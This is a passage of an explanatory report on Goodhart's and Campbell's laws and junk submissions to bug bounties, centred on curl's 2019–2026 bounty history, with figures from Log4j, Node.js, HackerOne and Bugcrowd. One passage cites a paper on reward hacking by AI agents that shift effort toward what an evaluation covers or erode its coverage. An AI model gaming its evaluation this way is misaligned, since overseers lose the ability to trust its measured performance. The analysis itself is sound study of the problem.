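# What happens when a measured output is paid for: junk submissions to bounty programmes and proxy objectives in machine learning

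## What goes wrong when a measurement is paid for?

A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who delivers a specified result. Governments have offered bounties for dead pests, and software companies offer them for reports of security flaws, which are mistakes in a program that let an intruder read or change things they shouldn't be able to. These programmes find real flaws, but they also attract reports that describe no flaw, sometimes so many that reading them takes up time the payer meant to spend on repairs. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have written about the general problem of paying for a measured result since the 1970s, and engineers meet a version of it when they train a machine learning system to maximise a score.

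Suppose a small firm sells payroll software and wants it to be hard to break into. Nobody can tell how hard a program is to break into just by looking at it, so the firm pays for something it can count, offering $500 for each report of a security flaw that its engineers accept as real. In the first month, 40 reports arrive. The engineers spend about an hour on each and accept 12, so the firm pays out $6,000.

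The *true value* is what the payer wants, in this case safer software. The *measure* is what the payer counts and pays for, which is accepted reports. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for something hard to observe. *Triage* is reading the reports to decide which are real and how serious they are. The *valid share* is the proportion of reports that are real, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. A *junk submission* is a report with little or no value to the firm, whether or not its sender knows that.

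Even in this tiny programme, the number of accepted reports can differ from the true value in several ways. A sender can split one flaw into three reports. All twelve accepted reports could be about a help page that nobody visits, which would leave the salary database as exposed as before. The count also leaves out the 28 hours that the engineers spent on the 28 reports they didn't accept.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

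The best-known statement of the problem began as an aside about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they tried to control the quantity of money instead. Money can be counted in several ways (cash alone, or cash plus various bank deposits), and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income and hence with inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that the banks had chosen as targets, though an oil shock and a property bust might have explained some general loosening. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse"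 once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Some of the pattern he noticed could have come from luck, because whichever quantity had looked steadiest when the target was chosen was probably a little less steady than it looked. But he also expects the effect in general, because people who face a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. He adds that the authorities also want to show success and may ignore it when they notice someone manipulating the figure, a point that later users of the law often omit.

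The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), where she wrote that once a measure becomes a target, "it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper, on the inspection of British universities, cited a 1996 essay on the history of accountability by Keith Hoskin, who restated the law as saying that every measure turned into a target becomes a bad one. Goodhart's own sentence uses neither "measure" nor "target". One of Strathern's examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less you can learn from it about any particular student. Her wording is stronger than the evidence behind it. In this report, Goodhart's law means the weaker claim that a measure under pressure can become a worse guide without becoming useless.

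The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, proposed that the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His first example was Chicago, where officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in voting and hardly any in the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for much. He took this evidence seriously but conceded that it was mostly anecdotal.

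Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, follows Jeff Rodamar's research in giving Campbell priority over Goodhart. Campbell gave a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart presented his in Sydney, and had published related ideas from 1969 onwards. The two men made slightly different points, though both are now known by Goodhart's name. As Manheim reads them, Campbell was concerned with participants who exploit a metric, and Goodhart with an inference that stops holding when the rules change. The bounty problem is closer to Campbell's point.

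### Rewarding A while hoping for B

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 paper, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) argues that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do those things, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". He concludes that managers who complain about their staff should look first at what they are paying for.

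One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers who were paid too much usually didn't complain. Clerks often could not tell from the doctor's statement which of two operations had taken place, and writing to ask would have lowered another figure the firm tracked, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The firm therefore could not tell whether a low complaint count came from accurate work or from overpayment.

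The 1995 update adds a case about paid evaluators. In Broward County, Florida, courts appointed experts to examine elderly or disabled people and say whether they could manage their own affairs. For the same examination, a psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr plainly expects readers to conclude that the fees influenced the findings. The fee schedule is indefensible, but the high rate of incapacity findings alone doesn't show how much the fees mattered, because families may bring few cases to court unless the person is already badly impaired. Estimating the effect would require the rate from a county that paid a flat fee.

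### Diversion, manufacture and entry

The cases in Campbell and Kerr mix together several kinds of behaviour that it helps to keep apart, because they call for different remedies.

People already doing the work can shift their effort towards whatever is measured, which this report calls *diversion*. Campbell cites the literature on Soviet industry, where a nail factory with a target in tonnes made its largest nails and one with a target in units made its smallest. He also describes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Nobody in these cases faked the nails or the job placements.

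*Manufacture* means producing the counted thing without the value that normally comes with it. American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. Some did not record complaints until they had solved them. Others let burglars caught in the act earn lighter sentences by confessing to old burglaries, some of which the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed they had not committed. In Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to struggling pupils' gains on an achievement test taught them the answers to questions on that test. The contractors argued that a higher score on the test was exactly the goal everyone had agreed on. Another example is the often-repeated but poorly documented story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

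Police officers, clerks and factory managers were already employed when they were given targets. An open offer also attracts people who would not have come without the reward, an effect called *entry*. The payer wants some entry, because a bounty may reach a gifted stranger whom the firm could never have hired, and Manheim observes that prize competitions lose participants when people expect unfair treatment. But an offer open to that stranger is also open to everybody else. An employer can partly protect itself by choosing and training its people. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994), a reply to Kerr, objects to his ideal of an organisation in which "no one needs goodness" and argues that training should make goodness part of what people bring to the job. Whatever the merits of that inside a company, someone running an open bounty has never met most of the senders, so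 cannot choose or train them.

Junk submissions come mostly from manufacture, where people produce reports without finding a real flaw, and entry, where the payment attracts newcomers. A junk report presents a harmless quirk as an emergency or describes an attack that does not work. Skilled flaw-hunters may also divert their effort to quick, shallow flaws because these pay as well per hour as deep ones. The payer may regret that, but those reports are true and so are not junk. Manufacture and entry often occur together, when a newcomer who cannot find a flaw sends a report anyway, perhaps sincerely believing it.

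A large volume of junk can also make the checking worse. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI agents, draws a related distinction. In its "Goodhart regime", an agent moves effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, and the evaluation stays as good as it was. In its "Campbell regime", the agent's behaviour reduces how much the evaluation can cover, so improvements to the evaluation may not keep up. The paper presents this as a conjecture. Something similar could happen in a bounty programme, where engineers with ten times as many reports to read would read each one less carefully and miss some of the real ones.

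### How a bug bounty works

Kerr ends his update with some everyday arrangements that do work, such as promising the neighbour's boy five dollars for cutting the lawn, to be paid after you have inspected it. A bug bounty, the usual name for a bounty on software flaws, has the same design, since it pays only for reports that pass an inspection. However, a bug report is harder to inspect than a lawn.

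The payer first publishes a policy that lists the products people may test, the kinds of flaw that do not qualify, and the payments, which rise with severity. In it, the payer usually also promises not to take legal action against anyone who tests in good faith and follows the rules. Hunters then search at their own expense, whether it takes ten minutes or three weeks, and earn nothing if they find no flaw. They normally earn nothing either if another hunter has already reported the same flaw.

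A report should state what the flaw is, how to reproduce it step by step, and what an attacker could gain from it. Many include a short piece of code that demonstrates the attack. The report then goes to triage, where the payer needs a reviewer to check that the policy covers the product and that nobody has reported the flaw before, then set up the software and follow the steps. If the attack works, the reviewer rates its severity, often on a standard scale from 0 to 10. If it fails, the reviewer still has to work out whether the claim is false or the instructions were bad, and may write back to ask, so a false report can take longer to deal with than a true one. A careful engineer can confirm a working demonstration in minutes but can spend an afternoon checking a vague claim about a large program.

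Some programmes pay as soon as they accept a report, and others pay only after engineers have fixed the flaw. The payer also bears the cost of the fix, but does so willingly. The payer and the hunter may later agree to publish the details, with credit to the hunter.

Many payers run their bounty programmes through a platform. HackerOne is among the largest, and Bugcrowd is a long-established competitor. The platform charges the payer to host the policy page, receive reports, pass on payments and keep a record of how each hunter's earlier reports fared. For an additional fee, its staff will do the first round of triage, closing the obvious junk and duplicates and forwarding the rest. They read reports all day and are probably quicker at it, but somebody still has to read every report, and the payer still pays for that. Engineers who know the code must then judge the forwarded reports. In an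 open-source project, where volunteers maintain software that anyone may use for free, those engineers may be doing this in their evenings.

### When a paid measure is still worth paying for

Paying for a measured output can still be worthwhile, depending on when the measure fails and how much damage the failure does. Manheim, whose paper is mostly about how metrics fail, credits them with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education, though he does not quantify the gains. Kerr allows that simple numerical standards may succeed where the work is highly predictable. Campbell thought the American census and cost-of-living index were relatively immune to distortion and wanted to know what protected them. He also noted that an outside evaluator caught the contractors in Texarkana. Mathematical treatments of Goodhart's law also leave room for success. *Take Goodhart Seriously*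 (2025) reports their finding that optimising a proxy harder can stay useful, become useless or do harm, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

For the payroll firm a little arithmetic gives an answer. Suppose that learning of a real flaw is worth *V* dollars to the firm, that it pays a bounty *b* for each one, and that reading any report, good or bad, costs *c*. If *N* reports arrive and a share *s* of them are real, the programme is worth

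*N* × [*s* × (*V* − *b*) − *c*]

and it pays for itself as long as *s* is greater than *c* / (*V* − *b*). Let *V* be $2,500, *b* $500 and *c* $100. The firm then breaks even at a valid share of 5%. In its first month, with 12 real reports out of 40, it comes out $20,000 ahead. Now suppose word gets round, and a later month brings 400 reports of which 16 are real. The firm has learned of more flaws than before, and every report it paid for was sound. But the valid share has dropped to 4%, the reading has cost $40,000, and the programme has lost $8,000.

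Strathern's sentence does not quite fit that second month. Accepted reports were as good a measure as before because the engineers kept checking, but keeping the measure good cost more. A firm that watched only its count of accepted reports would have seen an improvement. The least certain number in the sum is *V*. It is the true value in dollars, and the firm started counting reports because it could not observe that value directly.

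## What happened when curl paid for security reports, and when it stopped?

The payroll firm is invented, but the open-source project curl went through something close to the firm's bad month for most of 2025. curl is a program and library that other software uses to send and fetch data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers all contain it, and Daniel Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure*. Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. He has published the project's figures on security reports as he went along, including some that cast doubt on his own decisions. The case is therefore well documented, though nearly all of the evidence comes from him.

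### The paid years

After a few half-hearted attempts, curl opened a proper bounty programme on HackerOne in April 2019. Rewards eventually ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels. At first curl paid the rewards from its sponsors' donations. Later the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that collects money from companies, took over the payments. The project's own security team read the reports and alone decided which were real. In the terms of the payroll firm's sum, outsiders covered the bounty *b* and the maintainers covered the reading cost *c*, so the rewards themselves never strained the project.

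By January 2024 the programme had received 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 of them as security flaws, a valid share of 15%, and another 77 had mostly pointed to ordinary bugs. The remaining two-thirds were neither. Stenberg wrote at the time that the rubbish had never been much of a problem. It came from people he called "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious-looking patterns and sent in whatever they found, and he could recognise it about as quickly as spam. The payroll sum used the same reading cost for every report, but in curl's early years a junk report took far less time to read than a real one. A programme can handle a lot of junk when it is that quick to read.

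By the time it closed, the programme had paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Stenberg still counts it as a success.

### Disproving one report

On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that lets two computers exchange messages over an open connection. In a buffer overflow, a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to run their own code. The report was neatly laid out, written in good English and proposed a fix. Its sender had a decent record on the platform.

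Stenberg sent the standard acknowledgement, then read the code three times and found no overflow. Nineteen minutes after his first reply, he asked where exactly the overflow was. The answers contained further inventions, so he kept asking until the afternoon, when he closed the report because there was no overflow. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but could not be sure. The sender could not have earned anything from the report, because the bounty did not cover the WebSocket code, which was still experimental.

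False reports often take a long time to reject, and this one took longer because its polished writing kept Stenberg from dismissing it immediately. He also didn't want to reject reports just for showing signs of AI writing, since people who write poor English may use the same tools to describe a real flaw.

Later fake reports came with evidence. Brockmeier describes one from May 2025 about a supposed attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. It included a demonstration program, instructions for setting up the test, and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report. Triage staff rely on demonstrations and debugger logs to tell careful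 reports from careless ones, and by 2025 anybody could produce convincing imitations of both in a few minutes.

### The valid share falls

In early July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported that about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were what Stenberg called AI slop, junk plainly written by a machine. Excluding those reports would have raised the valid share only to a little over 6%, still far below the 15% of earlier years, so obvious slop cannot account for the whole fall. The other reports had got worse too. Stenberg guessed that AI tools had misled many of their senders too, but left fewer traces in the text. He also considered that five years of bounty hunting might have used up the flaws that were easy to find.

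Volume rose during the year from about two reports a week to three or four. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how a team of seven experienced maintainers handled them. Somebody usually answered within the first hour. Assessing the claim then took between a few hours and several days, and generally occupied several members of the team. Security reports take priority over everything else, so even three or four a week took time away from developing curl.

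Before changing the bounty, Stenberg tried less drastic measures. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the sender had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did, which is unsurprising because an honest answer could only count against the report. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped somewhat, presumably with people who reported under a name they cared about, but the junk reports kept coming. HackerOne also lowered a sender's reputation score when curl rejected a report, but Stenberg thought the penalty was too small to matter.

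People kept suggesting that Stenberg charge a small fee for each report. He thought dropping the reward was simpler. Taking payments from all over the world is complicated, refunds and disputed charges would make more work for the maintainers, and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule out charging a fee later.

By mid-January 2026, curl had already received twenty submissions that year. Seven had arrived within sixteen hours, and none of those seven was a vulnerability, TechRadar reported in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Curl stopped the programme at the end of that month. In its new policy, the project explained that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith, and said it would not help anyone claim a reward from another source. Stenberg moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, where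 curl keeps its code, partly to make the change obvious. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the cause and that the reports might keep coming.

### A quiet February

Stenberg's first impression, posted on 4 February 2026, was that "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference". In the 12 February issue of *Daniel's week*, his email to subscribers, he said that the number of reports had gone down but that he couldn't tell whether the new platform was the reason. Some slop had already reached the GitHub inbox. By 25 February the inflow had "dried out substantially" (*curl security moves again*, 2026), and he was still unsure why. Perhaps the senders had not worked out where to send reports.

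GitHub had meanwhile proved a poor place to handle reports, because the team could not publish rejected ones, label slop so it could be counted later, or discuss a report without its sender seeing. From 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, with no reward. According to *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026, the team had received eight reports through GitHub, one of which identified a real flaw. New reports began to arrive as soon as the HackerOne inbox reopened, and Stenberg felt that people had been waiting for it.

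In *Daniel's week* of 13 March 2026, Stenberg noted that no reporter had asked about the missing reward since the change, so they seem to have known there was no money. He thought the slop might have become less frequent, but said it was far too early to tell.

### More reports, and better ones

In late April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the team was confirming 15 to 16% of them, which put the valid share back at or slightly above its old level. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI help, and many now came with working demonstrations. More of the rejected reports than before described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Later in the year he put these at about 43% of all reports, which, with the valid share, leaves roughly four in ten that identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Stenberg's statement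 that the slop had practically gone refers only to invented functions and faked crashes.

Good reports were harder on the maintainers than bad ones. Once the team confirms a flaw, somebody has to write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, and publish an advisory. Around the end of May, more than one report a day was coming in. The team had twelve confirmed flaws waiting with half the release cycle still to go, a record for the project. They did the repairs willingly, but the work was wearing them out. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on the queue, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

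In July the maintainers stopped accepting any vulnerability reports, and a notice on the HackerOne page asked people to come back in August. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg recalled only one report in July, which was sent to his private address and which he ignored. He thought the break might have been the project's best decision in a long while. He doubted that attackers had gained anything from it, but he did not yet know.

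The reports resumed in August. By 18 September 2026, curl had published 45 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws) that year and had at least 20 more on the way, according to *Daniel's week* of that date. In May the project had forecast 55 for the whole year. The release of 14 October fixed 24 more flaws, including the first since 2023 that the team rated high-severity. Within days, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

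That burst led to another change of rules. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced on 20 October that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity on GitHub, where anyone can read them. Only high and critical ones would stay private on HackerOne. He hoped that outsiders would take on some of the work by checking claims and spotting related mistakes before a release, though he did not expect each report to involve less work. The drawback was that attackers would learn of minor flaws slightly sooner. Some people worried that a reporter might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg considered the risk low because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

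He wanted to ignore the most trivial flaws, but if curl rejects a report, the reporter can appeal and another body may issue the CVE. The team decided instead to set a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many recent reports described combinations of options so odd that real applications were unlikely to use them.

### Forty-five findings in one email

A large batch of reported vulnerabilities soon tested the raised standard. Anthropic, the AI company, runs a service called OSS Scanner that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. After Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw that curl fixed in October, one of curl's maintainers signed the project up for the service. On 5 November a single email arrived announcing 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one as medium and 44 as low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the team's assessment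 of them.

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these proposed replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem of some kind, a far higher share than curl's human reporters managed in the paid years. As claims about vulnerabilities, 11% were correct. That is lower than the average for 2026, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the team had just tightened its definition. Stenberg concluded that the work was of high quality but that far too many findings were labelled as vulnerabilities. He added that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

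In 2025, people seemed to exaggerate severity for money. Stenberg said every report claimed to be critical because of the dream of a $10,000 payment. The scanner's batch also overstated severity, though less wildly, and no bounty was on offer for it. Stenberg observes that AI tools are bad at judging where a bug becomes a vulnerability, and that human reporters always have been too. So an inflated claim alone is not evidence that its sender was after the reward.

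In *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, Stenberg said that curl was still receiving a large number of reports, which were now harder to count because most went to GitHub. OSS Scanner had sent another 25 findings, all of low severity, and the team had put them aside until after the release due on 9 December. Another 19 CVEs were waiting for that release. With the earlier 45 and 24, they bring the year's total to 88, compared with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in the almost seven years when curl paid for reports. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the CVEs include flaws found by any route and any reported before the payments stopped.

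### How much did the money matter?

curl changed its payment and its platform on the same day, changed the platform back a month later, and did all this while AI tools were improving quickly.

| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | 415, under two a week | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Two a week, later three or four | Below 5% |
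| February 2026 | No | GitHub | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Most of the drop in reports in February probably came from the move to GitHub rather than from removing the reward. Curl paid nothing in either February or March, yet reports came back as soon as it returned to HackerOne. The closure in July also supports this explanation, because most people who find the usual reporting channel closed do not look for another. One of February's eight reports described a real flaw, but that does not suggest that quality had recovered. Even if the valid share had still been 5%, eight reports would include at least one real flaw about a third of the time.

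The effect on quality is harder to judge, because the invented reports faded away at about the time the reward ended. If ending the reward had only driven off junk senders, two-thirds of all reports would have had to disappear for the valid share to rise from 5% to 15%. Instead the volume doubled, so curl was receiving more than six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as before, an increase that ending the reward cannot explain. The increase also shows that curl had not run short of flaws, although it may have run short of those that people could find without the newer tools.

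Better tools explain both changes, and Stenberg leans towards this explanation. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that the lies in AI-written reports have almost all stopped and that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some degree. When he asked on social media in April whether other projects had noticed the same shift, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and people with nothing to report had little reason to answer, but so many projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards that spring. Some people who sent junk reports to curl may well have left when it stopped paying, but the figures can be explained without that.

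It is unclear why curl was hit so hard in 2025. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, the number of reports sent to curl rose steeply, while the numbers for the other projects stayed flat or dipped slightly. Stenberg published this comparison and, in the same passage, said the money was probably a big part of the explanation. But the other projects were paying too, and curl had paid since 2019 without being flooded until late 2024, so the reward alone cannot explain the sudden change. It could still have mattered in combination with tools that let people write a plausible report with almost no effort, but then something else must have steered the senders towards curl. The project's fame is an obvious candidate, though Stenberg leaves the question open.

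Junk reports also turned up where there was no reward. After the talk in Brussels, a member of the audience said that such reports had risen by 600% at their project, which had never offered a bounty, and asked what they could do. This is one person's remark, and it came without a starting figure, so the rise could have been from one report to seven.

Reporters could also gain reputation from finding flaws in curl. In 2022 Stenberg described a confirmed flaw as a feather in a researcher's hat, and that reward remained after payments ended in January 2026. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the security company Aisle pointed its AI tools at curl for about a year, which led to 35 published CVEs, more than any other group or individual has found. Stenberg has only praise for the collaboration. Aisle, which sells security software, announced six new curl CVEs in a company blog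 post, more than twice as many as the nearest competing AI product (AISLE, 2026). The company also attributed a wave of research on curl to Stenberg's 11 May post about Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found one flaw in curl. Publicity may have added to the number of reports that summer, but the volume had already doubled by April.

After January, people still wanted something countable from curl, the published CVE. The project paid no money for CVEs, but they were still a burden on it. The new reports mostly fit diversion better than manufacture. The flaws are real, but much of the effort goes into ones that hardly matter, because a flaw that needs an absurd combination of settings still gets a CVE number. Some of the effort did go into more important flaws, and the serious one fixed in October was also reported without a bounty.

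Curl was prominent enough to attract a heavy load of reports, and a large number of real ones, without paying. A little-known program that no company wants to mention in its advertising might attract neither without a bounty. Stenberg had expected his most valued reporters to stay. The flow of real flaws is consistent with that, but the published figures do not track individuals, so they would not show whether a skilled hunter had left. They also do not show what would have happened in 2026 if curl had gone on paying. Even at the old minimum of $500 each, reporters would have earned $44,000 for the year's 88 CVEs, and nobody knows how many more people that money would have attracted when curl was already receiving ten reports a day. Estimating that would require a similar project that kept its bounty and its platform through the same spring.

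## Which other bounties have drawn worthless claims?

The curl figures don't show how much the money mattered, and curl may be an unusual project. Other payers have had similar trouble, some of them before language models could write a report and some with offers unrelated to software flaws. The records are very uneven. A few payers counted what they received, several said they were flooded but gave no numbers, and the story that gave the problem its popular name is almost undocumented.

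### Junk before AI

Bug bounty programmes received many worthless reports long before chatbots could write them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, gives figures that two platforms had published by 2016. HackerOne counted 54% of all submissions as invalid before it began to tackle the problem in 2015. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of the submissions to its public programmes invalid between January 2013 and June 2015.

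In the paper, invalid reports include spam, reports of flaws that do not exist or do no harm, and reports on products outside a programme's policy. Laszka and colleagues trace part of the problem to automated scanners, which probe a website for known kinds of weakness and raise many false alarms. Checking each alarm takes time, so some hunters submitted the scanner's output unchecked, a decade before hunters began generating reports with language models.

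HackerOne said the share of invalid reports fell to around 25% after it let programmes turn away people with poor records and limit how often anyone could report. The figure comes from the company itself, which was offering these features to customers. If the figure is roughly right, the share halved even though reports were no harder to write.

All these rates look better than curl's early valid share of 15%, but they count different things. The paper's list of invalid reports does not include duplicates of known flaws, though these are worth almost nothing to the payer. Curl's figure leaves out reports that described ordinary bugs.

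An influx of bug hunters can produce wasteful duplicate reports even if nobody cheats. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research on the Covid-19 pandemic, when many more people took up bug hunting and duplicates grew faster than the number of hunters. Each duplicate described a real flaw that the payer already knew about.

### Bugcrowd's queue

In 2025 Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, said in TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* that submissions had gone up by 500 a week and most involved AI in some way, but that AI had not yet caused a significant rise in junk. The following March, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, excluding legitimate reports that hackers had produced in the traditional way. The new reports had thin evidence and template write-ups, and their senders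 had probably not checked them. The company compared them to the unchecked scanner reports of earlier years.

A queue can grow by 334%, to more than four times its original length, without four times as many reports coming in. Suppose a platform clears 1,000 reports a week and has 1,000 waiting. If arrivals rise to 2,100 a week and the staff work no faster, about 4,300 reports will be waiting three weeks later. Bugcrowd's submissions may therefore only have doubled, but the company gave no starting figure, so it is impossible to say.

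Bugcrowd's investigation found several kinds of sender. Some were newcomers who let AI agents hunt for bugs and did not check the results. Others ran automated pipelines that sent nearly identical reports in bulk. A third group were security firms that seemed to be training their own AI systems. Bugcrowd believed these firms were sending thin reports from many fake accounts and using its triage verdicts to teach a model which findings count as valid. Because rejections are also useful for training, such a firm would have a reason to send junk even if the bounty were zero. Bugcrowd named no firms, and its evidence was a pattern it had noticed among accounts.

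In a later post, *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, Bugcrowd attributed the growth almost entirely to low-quality submissions. The company said this happened because convincing reports had become easy to produce but were still hard to check.

Intigriti, a European competitor, describes a growing number of reports but no change in the share accepted. According to its *Common AI misconceptions debugged*, newcomers have always had perhaps 15% of their reports accepted, and with AI the same person may send five reports in the time that two used to take. Intigriti admits that its submission data cannot prove that AI caused the increase.

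Even on Intigriti's account, though, a platform's overall valid share can fall. Suppose experienced hunters send 100 reports, of which 60 are valid, and newcomers send 100, of which 15 are valid. The valid share is 37.5%. If the newcomers then send 250 reports with the same accuracy, and the experienced hunters' reports don't change, the valid share drops to 28%, although nobody has become less careful and the payer gets about 22 more valid reports. A falling valid share is therefore weak evidence about whether people are acting in bad faith.

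HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and roughly a quarter were valid and exploitable, according to company figures cited in The CyberSec Guru's blog post *What Happened to HackerOne*. That share isn't directly comparable with the old figure of 25% invalid, because a duplicate or a harmless bug could avoid being labelled "invalid" in 2016 and still not count as "valid and exploitable" in 2026.

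### Log4j, Node.js and the Internet Bug Bounty

The best small set of numbers outside curl comes from Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. The Log4Shell flaw caused a worldwide emergency in 2021, and Log4j's bounty programme is meant to help prevent another. As with curl, volunteers read the reports and an outside funder, here Germany's Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, pays the rewards.

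One of the project's maintainers published the counts in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* (ppkarwasz, 2026). From July 2024 to November 2025 the project received 32 reports, just under two a month, and three of them led to published vulnerabilities. It then received 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February, about nine times the earlier rate. Over those three months the community opened only about 20 ordinary bug reports. The maintainer called the surge effectively a denial of service, the term for an attack that disables a system by flooding it with requests.

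A second source supports these figures. YesWeHack's *Log4j bug bounty program*, the page where hunters sign up, at one point showed 69 reports, the same as the total of the maintainer's counts at the end of January. The maximum reward listed for a critical flaw was €10,000, but the largest listed as paid was €1,750.

The share of valid reports is less certain. ppkarwasz estimated that perhaps one in twenty described a legitimate problem, even a minor one. That matches the break-even rate in the payroll firm's calculation, but the firm valued each real flaw at $2,500. Two or three minor problems are little to gain from 50 reports that volunteers had to treat as urgent.

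Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser, was one of the projects whose report numbers stayed flat while curl's climbed in Stenberg's published comparison. Then, between 15 December and 15 January, it received more than 30 reports, though its maintainers did not say how many were valid. In *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), they wrote that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and now exceeded what they could handle. They began to restrict who could report.

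curl, Log4j and Node.js all had a surge within about two months of each other, and none of their maintainers mentions raising the rewards. So the cause was probably something that reached all three projects at once, most likely better or cheaper AI tools.

That spring, Node.js stopped paying for reports because it lost its funding, not because of junk reports. Since 2016 the rewards had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that also paid curl's. HackerOne, which runs the fund, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the project had no say in this and no budget of its own to replace the money. Node.js still accepts reports through HackerOne.

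HackerOne (2026) said it paused the Internet Bug Bounty because AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them, and it wanted to rethink the incentives. Junk reports were not the reason, and the fund's rules already protected it from paying for them. It paid only after a project had accepted a flaw, fixed it and published an advisory, with 80% of the reward going to the finder and 20% to the project. Volunteers had therefore rejected the false reports, in their own time, before a claim reached the fund. When discovery speeds up, a fund like this risks a larger bill for real flaws, though HackerOne did not give that as its reason. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million by the time of the pause, according to an InfoWorld article excerpted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

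According to HackerOne, the Internet Bug Bounty had the same problem as curl in the summer of 2026, when the reports were good but described too many bugs to fix. Even so, it often appears in lists of programmes killed by AI slop.

### Google's pause

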